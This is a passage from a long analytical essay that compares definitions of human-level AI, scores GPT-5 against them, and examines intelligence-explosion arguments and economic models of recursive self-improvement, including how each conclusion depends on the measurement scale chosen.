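The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can achieve almost any level of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. If two programs learn to play an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after twenty practice games and the other after twenty million, a performance test would rate them the same. On Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent, provided its makers had not built the relevant knowledge into it. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure this efficiency. His definition doesn't specify how efficiently a machine must learn to count as human-level. Murray Shanahan had proposed a rough threshold in 2015, requiring that an AGI be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can.

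Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most exact definition of all in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, as Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts it, intelligence measures an agent's ability to perform well in a large range of environments. The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
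- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. It could be a maze, a game or a simulated stock market. E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, as long as the total reward stays within a fixed limit.
- V(π, μ) is the agent's score, the total reward we should expect it to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
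- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because, if every possible problem counted equally, no method would do better than any other on average. This result is one of the "no free lunch" theorems, and people sometimes cite it as proof that general intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

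A toy case with only three environments shows how the formula works.

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Agent A gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525. Agent B gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.475. So A is more intelligent, although it does worse in two environments out of three.

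But K depends on the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, because one language has a ready-made command for something that takes many lines in the other. Suppose a different machine makes environment 2 the simplest, with a K of 1, and gives environment 1 a K of 2. Agent A now gets 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.35, and B gets 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.575. B is now well ahead, although both agents and their scores in each environment are the same as before.

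This is a problem for the full measure too. Changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that this is harmless for predicting a sequence, since it adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, but there is no similar guarantee for agents that act. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score on the measure. But Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI comes arbitrarily close to the bottom if we score agents using a suitably different machine. With a suitable choice of machine, any agent that a computer could run can also come arbitrarily close to the top, including one that repeats a single action forever. One could insist on a "natural" machine, such as one that needs only a short program to translate from some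 standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

Critics have also objected to the weighting. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few below that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

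Legg and Hutter wanted the precision that the definitional objection demands. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) wrote that without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers would lack reliable ways to measure progress. Legg and Hutter's formula is precise, but Legg and Veness acknowledged that it does not directly provide a practical test, because a computer can only approximate the true value, never calculate it exactly. The formula also sets no threshold for human-level intelligence. Hutter considers this an advantage, since intelligence comes in degrees and any threshold would be arbitrary.

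### Percentiles and profiles

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, began with definitions other people had proposed. One came from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could discuss many topics and attempt many tasks in several languages. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was essential but replied that a system that writes code or does mathematics unreliably isn't good enough.

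They drew up six principles for a definition of AGI:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it.
2. Require both generality and good performance.
3. Include mental tasks, and abilities such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but do not require physical ones.
4. Count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
5. Use realistic tasks that people value, even if they are harder to score automatically.
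6. Define a series of levels instead of a single finishing line.

"Levels of AGI" ranks general systems by how well they perform most cognitive tasks compared with people. An Emerging system, the lowest level of AGI, is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those with the skill relevant to each task, so a machine's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English. The paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging as of September 2023, and judged Competent the closest match to what most people had meant by AGI. But it did not choose the tasks, and said that systems could not be classified unambiguously without a standard set of tasks.

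*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists tasks for testing ten abilities, which it takes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, developed by psychologists from more than a century of human test results. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

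| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

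The zeros for memory storage come from tasks such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day, or the plot of a film from the previous weekend. The low speed scores partly reflect slow handling of sounds and images. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, with no official score for anything newer than GPT-5.

A score of 100% is also harder to get than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone highly proficient at everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree. Many graduates would presumably score lower.

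### What the definitions imply about GPT-5

| Definition | GPT-5 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wide range of topics and tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Meets | They thought weaker models from 2023 already qualified. |
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Meets | Its predecessors already had this rating. |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Undecided | There is no standard set of tasks. |
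| Turing's game | Undecided | GPT-4.5 did well in some versions, but the study of GPT-5 did not allow conversation. |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Undecided, probably fails | There is no agreed list of work, and no evidence that GPT-5 could do most of it alone. |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Undecided | Nobody can calculate the score, and there is no human threshold. |
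| Employment test (Nilsson) | Fails | A language model cannot fit a boiler or drive a lorry. |
| Efficiency at learning new skills (Chollet) | Fails, if ARC-AGI-2 is the test | It solved between 10% and 18% of the puzzles, depending on the version. |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Fails | It scored 57%, with nothing for memory storage. |

By Fine's method, the statement that GPT-5 was AGI comes out unsettled, unless we first rule out some of the definitions.

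The cases are undecided for different reasons. A large enough experiment could settle whether GPT-5 passes Turing's game. To test it for Competent AGI, someone would first have to choose the tasks, and different choices might give different answers. More testing would not help with Legg and Hutter's measure until someone chose a reference machine and a threshold.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checks one claim against several definitions of AGI. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under a performance-based definition that lets the claimant choose the tasks. Definitions based on levels, test batteries or learning efficiency did not support it, and the economic definitions left it undecided because there was not enough evidence about whether the systems could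 replace workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and nobody has checked whether other people would score them the same way.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Much of the disagreement is about which humans a machine has to match. Depending on the definition, it must match an unskilled person, a typical skilled adult, a well-educated adult or everyone in the workforce. Morris and colleagues placed OpenAI's definition at their Exceptional level, which means matching the top 1% of skilled adults. Someone else might read "outperform humans" in that definition as beating the average worker, which would put the definition two levels lower.

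The choice of tasks matters just as much, especially whether they include physical work. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started with a theory of human abilities, one version of which lists sixteen, and left out six that were physical or sensory because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensing and movement half of its score for generality. If GPT-5 kept its 57% on the mental half and got zero on the physical half, its score would drop to 28.5%. This comparison is rough because the two lists of mental abilities also differ.

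Definitions may also disagree about whether a system must be able to learn or only perform well. A language model can handle a long project by keeping all its documents in its context window, even if it cannot permanently learn anything from them. Hendrycks and colleagues call this workaround a "capability contortion". They think it hides a missing ability and breaks down on work that takes days or weeks. But if we judge systems only by what they can do, as Morris and colleagues recommend, a successful workaround counts as much as long-term memory. The two groups would probably agree about a system that failed at long projects, but they might disagree about one that succeeded by rereading its own notes.

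Finally, we can combine the scores by taking *the average or the weakest ability*. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average allows brilliance at mathematics to make up for having no memory. His alternative uses the generalised mean,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities. If p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores drag the result down more and more, until it approaches the weakest score alone. GPT-5 gets 58% at p = 1 (Fourati used an earlier version of the scores), 50% at p = 0.5 and 0% at p = −1. Averaging the results for all values of p between −1 and 1 gives 24%.

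We shouldn't take the 24% too seriously. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a millionth, which gives GPT-5 16%. Replacing them with one per cent would have given about 39%. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, but the two scales are unrelated, so this may be a coincidence.

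His basic complaint is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede it. They say that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores along with the total. But the method of combining the scores doesn't affect whether a system is AGI by their definition, because an average of 100% requires full marks for everything, and full marks for everything give 100% under any other method too. The method does affect claims about how close we are, such as the claim that GPT-5 was about halfway to AGI.

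### Can a definition avoid depending on the economy, or on values?

Julian Togelius, an AI researcher who has written a book on AGI, thinks we should stop using the term (*Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, 2025). The best definition he can offer is a system that can do about 90% of economically important non-physical tasks as well and as cheaply as an average professional. He calls even this "irredeemably broken", because which tasks are important depends on the technology we already have. Copying manuscripts by hand and setting type, for example, were once important work that has since been automated. If AGI means automating most of the important work of the day, he argues, we have already reached it several times.

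Togelius considers two ways to choose the tasks that define AGI. We could use the list of tasks as of January 2025, but then AGI would mean something else a year later. Or we could include every task that will ever become important, but then we would have to wait decades to find out whether a system qualified.

Nilsson saw part of the problem. He expected many jobs to disappear, as making buggy whips had, so he asked only whether machines could do the jobs, not whether they had taken them over. This separates ability from use, but it doesn't specify which year's jobs to include. Some forecasters choose a year. Aguilera Briones mentions a threshold of more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, judged by whether automation is feasible.

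Basing the definition on the tasks of a particular date seems a better solution than Togelius allows. Economists do something similar when they measure growth across decades using the prices of a chosen base year. Whether a system can do 90% of the tasks of January 2025 will still be a clear question in 2040, even if people are more interested in other tasks by then. But Togelius is right that a dated list leaves out something important. People who lose one kind of work learn another, and a machine could do everything on the 2025 list without being able to learn a job invented in 2030. Anyone who cares about this ability to learn needs a definition more like Shanahan's or Chollet's.

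Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) make a more general criticism in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to say it is good, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide what is worth being good at. Definitions based on economic value treat unpaid work as less important. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, which seem no harder to test than mental ones, and prefer tasks that people value, even though their stated aim of a common language for comparing systems sounds neutral.

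Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider value judgments unavoidable in defining human-level AI, and object to presenting them as purely technical choices. People can disagree about whether memory should count for a tenth of the total score, but anyone who gives GPT-5 the memory tasks should find the same failures. Some choices also have reasons that don't depend on values. For example, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say one possible reason to leave human-like thought processes out of a definition is that whether a machine needs them to get human-like results is an empirical question.

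Even so, the choices can affect who counts as matching human intelligence. A blind mathematician would lose all ten points for visual processing on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, and so could never score 100%. The researchers could reply that the scale is for machines, and that a machine without sight lacks something most people have. That is a reasonable basis for a test of machines, but it means a score below 100% does not show that a mind falls short of human-level intelligence in the ordinary sense.

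## Can an intelligence explosion be analysed without a definition of intelligence?

The definitions of human-level AI classify GPT-5 differently because each sets a different threshold. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones even faster. People can agree on how this process works without agreeing on which point in it to call human-level. But "better" and "faster" are comparisons, so we need to know what kind of measurement each step of the argument requires.

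### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, called a machine ultraintelligent if it could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument is very short, and with one unstated step filled in, it goes like this:

1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
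3. So the machine is far better than any person at designing machines.
4. People designed this machine, so it can design a better one.
5. The better machine can design a better one still, and so on, until human intelligence is left far behind.

The first three steps need no overall measure of intelligence. Good's definition compares the machine with people one activity at a time, and we can tell who is better at chess or at proving theorems without combining the results into a single score. This makes the standard very high, since a machine that was worse than the best person at even one intellectual activity would not qualify.

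Step 4 requires a way to say that one machine is better than another. For the chain to continue, the new machine only has to be better at designing machines.

Step 5 requires more than a ranking of the machines, because we can't know whether there would be an explosion without knowing how large the improvements are. A series of machines could keep improving and still approach a limit, as the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, ... approaches 2.

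### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out a longer version of the argument and defended each part separately. He is the philosopher who won the bet with Koch about consciousness. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

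1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also assumes that nothing, such as a war or a decision not to build the next machine, stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

The first premise refers to a level of intelligence, but Chalmers's support for it hardly depends on where that level lies. He argues that the brain is a machine and that we will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. Such a simulation would count as human-level under most proposed definitions.

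The second premise requires that systems can be ranked by intelligence. Chalmers argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can improve, such as machine learning, and that the improved method will produce something more intelligent. Improving a method doesn't always have this effect. Chalmers notes that having better sex does not make our babies geniuses, and a more faithful simulation of a brain isn't more intelligent than a less faithful one.

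The third premise requires a scale. Chalmers uses δ (delta) for the first AI+'s improvement on its designers, and argues that if each machine can produce a successor at least δ better than itself, the series will eventually reach AI++. He suggests treating δ as a ratio. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, it takes 49 generations to produce one a hundred times as intelligent as the people who began the process.

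This reasoning depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that when a system's intelligence increases, its skill at designing other intelligent systems increases in proportion. He recognises that returns might diminish instead. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, the third is 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than the last, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers.

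Chalmers thinks the returns could be greater than proportionate. He argues that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the gap in ability was small. Without a scale of design ability, it is hard to see how either of them could show that he was right about the gap.

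Chalmers admits that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree reasonably well with our intuitions about intelligence.

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It requires two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with more G. H is a capacity we care about that rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If we can create a system with more G than we have, G will explode and H will explode with it. Chalmers leaves open which capacities would rise with G, but he finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would rise than the capacity to be happy.

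This version needs no single quantity called intelligence, but it still needs a scale, because Chalmers gives each system a number for G and compares the ratios of those numbers. If successive machines improve by 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, their values of G approach a limit, L. We can give each machine a new score, 1/(L − G), which ranks the machines in the same order. The new score nearly doubles with each generation, and after seven generations it is more than a hundred times its starting value. By Chalmers's test, a capacity measured this way amplifies itself without limit, although G never rises more than about 21% above its starting value. The argument therefore works only if we have a reason to prefer one score to the other.

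A *speed explosion* avoids this difficulty because we already have a good scale for time. Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and later stopped endorsing. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and that machines as capable as human researchers take over that work. After two years they run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years, by which time the speed has passed every finite limit. Physics would stop this before the speed became infinite, but once the machines match human researchers, the reasoning requires no measure of intelligence.

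### The same growth on different scales

A simple model shows exactly which claims depend on the choice of scale. Let I be a system's ability to design its successors, and suppose that

dI/dt = I^k

with I = 1 at time t = 0. Here k expresses how strongly present ability speeds up further progress, as φ did in the model of growing knowledge. Its solutions are (1 + t/2)² when k is 0.5, e^t when k is 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² when k is 1.5.

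| Time | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |

As in that model, growth is exponential when k is 1, and I passes every finite number in finite time only when k is above 1. When k is 1.5, this happens before t = 2.

Now suppose another researcher studies the same machines but reports J = I^a, where a is any positive number. If a is 2, for instance, a system that the first researcher scores at 3 gets a 9. By the chain rule,

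dJ/dt = a · I^(a−1) · I^k = a · J^(1 + (k−1)/a)

so the new exponent is 1 + (k − 1)/a. If k is greater than 1, so is the new exponent. If k is 1, the new exponent is 1, and if k is less than 1, so is the new exponent. The two researchers will therefore agree about whether growth is faster than exponential.

They may still disagree about whether it is accelerating. When k is 0.5, I grows by more each year than it did the year before. But if the second researcher uses a = 0.5, then J = 1 + t/2, which grows by the same amount every year. Thorstad makes a related distinction between absolute growth, the number of units gained, and relative growth, the percentage gained. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, but its relative rate is constant.

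Other scales change more than this. With J = ln I, exponential growth becomes a straight line. With J = I/(1 + I), the score can never exceed 1, so nothing can diverge. Here is the case of k = 1.5 on three scales:

| Time | I | ln I | I/(1 + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.94 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Approaching 2 | No limit | No limit | Approaches 1 |

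Someone who saw only the last column would think that progress was levelling off.

Some conclusions are the same on every scale that keeps the machines in the same order. Suppose a system can prove a certain theorem once I reaches 4. If k is 1.5, this happens at t = 1. The threshold is 1.4 on the logarithmic scale and 0.80 on the last scale, but the date is still t = 1. The order in which systems master different tasks also stays the same. A claim that a laboratory now does in a month what used to take it a year also holds on every scale, because it compares two lengths of time.

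It is harder to explain what "explosive" means without a definition of intelligence. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy points out that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially without making anyone unimaginably rich. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, it increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. The difference between these growth rates is meaningful only if a thousandfold increase in intelligence means something. Advocates of the intelligence explosion could avoid this problem by predicting what machines will do, for example a century's worth of today's medical research in five years.

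### Measuring AI research instead

Economists who study the feedback loop now mostly measure parts of the research process rather than intelligence. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start with *algorithmic efficiency*, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance. If the computing power needed halves, efficiency doubles. Efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model.

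In a standard form of their basic model, efficiency A grows according to

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

where R is research effort, including researchers, computing power for experiments and AI systems that do research. The constant λ (lambda) expresses how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and β (beta) how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as efficiency rises. The *return to research* is λ/β, the percentage by which efficiency rises in the long run for each 1% increase in effort.

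Now suppose that better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, so that R grows in proportion to A^m. Apart from a constant, the equation becomes dA/dt = A^k, with

k = 1 − β + λm

This is the simple feedback model again, with a measurable quantity in place of intelligence. The percentage growth rate rises by itself if k is greater than 1, or equivalently if the return to research multiplied by m is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, provided it happens without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power for training. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

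Their condition contradicts Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Machines could do all AI research and still not produce self-sustaining acceleration if new ideas became hard enough to find or some other input ran short. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

To estimate where AI stands, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their estimate has three parts:

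- Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so the return to research is about 1.
- Past models suggest that one more point on the index takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency.
- With a return of 1, it takes about 15% more research effort to get that much more efficiency, so each new point must make AI research at least 15% more productive to pay for the next.

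Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic employees surveyed for a later system card, the report a company publishes about a new model, said Claude made them about four times as productive. If we assume AI gave no speed-up at the start, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, which would have required research productivity to rise nearly tenfold over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are not currently strong enough to sustain acceleration on their own but seem to be strengthening.

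This method does not require the index to be the right measure of intelligence. If Epoch made every point twice as large, a given gain in efficiency would earn half as many points, but each point would add twice as much to research, so the product m would stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues note this in passing. It answers much of the objection that nobody can measure intelligence, because capability is only a middle step between better algorithms and more research.

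The cancellation has limits. The 9% figure is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may be worth far more to researchers than the early ones. To show that capability was accelerating, and not just algorithmic efficiency, someone would also have to justify their scale for measuring capability.

The larger problem is that the estimates of the measurable quantities are poor. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when all stages of development are included. If we put that into their calculation and change nothing else, the return to research becomes about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is below 9%. This doesn't show that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because research effort is probably also growing faster than they assumed. But better data could easily change their answer.

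### What self-reports can show

The fourfold gain comes from a survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI. Technical workers who answered a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Putting a twofold gain into the same calculation gives only about 4% per point. In an influential 2025 study that measured developers' work directly, AI made them less productive.

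Even an accurate answer to the survey would not be quite what the model requires, because an engineer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run, so the laboratory as a whole speeds up by less. Companies also publish figures that do not rely on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that the lines of code each of its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code does not necessarily make a program better. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, which shows how much the company used AI but not how much faster its research went.

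Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from the year before. A comparison like this only requires someone to judge which decision was better, so it doesn't depend on a scale of research skill, but it also can't measure how much progress the better decisions produced.

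Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a randomised experiment on how much research speeds up when people get a more capable model. They also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Narrow loops and fixed tasks

The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, so it could run without making AI better at most other things. Cunningham and colleagues separate the *narrow* capabilities that improve algorithms from the *broad* ones that affect the wider economy. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, probably in areas where machines can check their own results, such as software and mathematics. Whether a runaway process in AI laboratories would lead to general intelligence depends on which capacities rise with G, the question Chalmers raises.

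Even a narrow loop may stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI researchers learn to improve only one of them. If they reduce the computing power it uses to almost nothing, total efficiency nearly doubles but can't rise much further until somebody improves the other process.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures capability by how cheaply a system can do a fixed set of tasks to a given standard. He describes this as a local measure of research capability, "not a universal scalar measure of intelligence". His condition for self-amplification resembles the one epidemiologists use to decide whether an infection will spread:

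R = χ · a / σ

Here *a* is the amount by which better AI could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If *R* is greater than 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. If *R* is less than 1, the effect dies away.

Suppose a is 2, χ is 0.4 and σ is 1, so that R is 0.8. If the laboratory speeds up its reviews and χ rises to 0.6, R becomes 1.2, although the AI is no more intelligent. This is why Burtsev says that self-amplification need not begin at any particular level of capability. In his simulations, he chooses the levels that count as AGI and superintelligence separately from the equations for growth. Moving those levels changes when a system reaches them, but not how the process works.

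He also shows that several laboratories can cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. If each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.5 from the other's, the combined figure is 1.2, which someone studying each laboratory separately would miss.

Burtsev's measure still requires choices about which tasks to include, how much weight to give each one, and how to scale their cost. He uses the logarithm of cost, so a steady percentage fall counts as steady progress, whereas a plain ratio of old cost to new would make the same history look like acceleration. But he states these choices openly, and other researchers can change them and see how the results change.

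Economic output also has an established scale. In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an economic singularity, in which computers and software replace other inputs so readily that growth takes off. If this were happening, productivity growth should speed up and capital's share of national income should rise. He concluded from these tests that the singularity was not near, though his data predate today's language models. Thorstad treats such economic claims separately because they are weaker than the claim that machines' intelligence will explode. The economy is also a slow indicator. A survey of over 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This could be true even if AI research had begun to accelerate.

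### Is a single scale of intelligence confused?

Chollet, who later defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, rejected the intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. In a clip from the AI Podcast, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he said his first reason for questioning the idea was that it uses an implicit definition of intelligence. He argued in the essay that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his example, octopuses and humans are each good at being what they are, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem about average performance across all possible problems.

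Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem gives equal weight to universes in which the past tells us nothing about the future, and we do not live in one of those. In our universe, Yudkowsky argued, some ways of solving problems are plainly more general than others. He gave the example of predicting coin tosses:

- One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. It works well only for a coin with that bias.
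- Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias from earlier tosses. After four heads and no tails, for example, it gives tails a one in six chance on the next toss. It works for a coin with any fixed bias.
- A person can do this roughly and can also notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule would treat as a coin that lands heads a third of the time.

Humans are likewise more general than octopuses, since we have walked on the Moon. Such comparisons are a good answer to the claim that generality makes no sense, and they support the steps of the argument that need only an order of generality. But Yudkowsky describes this order as informal and applies it only to large differences. It doesn't measure how much more general a person is than Laplace's rule, so it cannot support the proportionality thesis.

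Chollet had another objection that does not depend on how we define intelligence. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that our environment, not our brain, now limits our intelligence, and that most of that intelligence is contained in our civilisation. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly separates an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance by using tools. Yudkowsky replied that civilisation had learned without a teacher, and that the program AlphaGo Zero had surpassed all human knowledge of Go after playing against itself for three days. But making a new chip requires a factory, unlike playing Go, which can be done entirely inside a computer.

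The recent models can account for this objection. Burtsev applies his equations to a whole system of researchers, laboratories, computers and AI. Cunningham and colleagues include computing power and data as possible bottlenecks. If Chollet is right about the environment, its effect should appear in these models as a low value of χ or a shortage of computing power for experiments.

Thorstad mentions several philosophers who doubt that general intelligence is a coherent concept, but he grants the concept for the sake of argument and attacks the assumptions about growth. He returns to the question of definition when he considers whether intelligence grows in proportion to hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so proportional growth would have made computers about 33 million times as intelligent over that period. Thorstad asks anyone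 who believes this to explain what sort of intelligence they mean, and why more of it would bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design AI.

He thinks intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Under the usual formula, a 400-point lead gives a player odds of about 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead gives odds of about 100 to 1. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Neither the rating nor the odds is a truer measure of intelligence than the other, so this evidence does not settle how fast intelligence has grown.

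Thorstad's evidence that good ideas become harder to find is stronger, because some of it consists of results and costs that anyone can count. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Estimates for AI suggest that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year while the effort to improve it also roughly tripled, so each tripling took about three times as much research as the one before.

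## How far does a forecast depend on the definition behind it?

People can discuss how an intelligence explosion would work without using the term "human-level", but anyone who predicts a date needs to predict it for a particular event. When one forecaster says 2030 and another says 2060, they may disagree about how fast AI is improving, or they may be predicting different events. The best evidence on how much the choice of event matters comes from surveys that put two versions of the question to researchers from the same population.

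### Tasks and occupations

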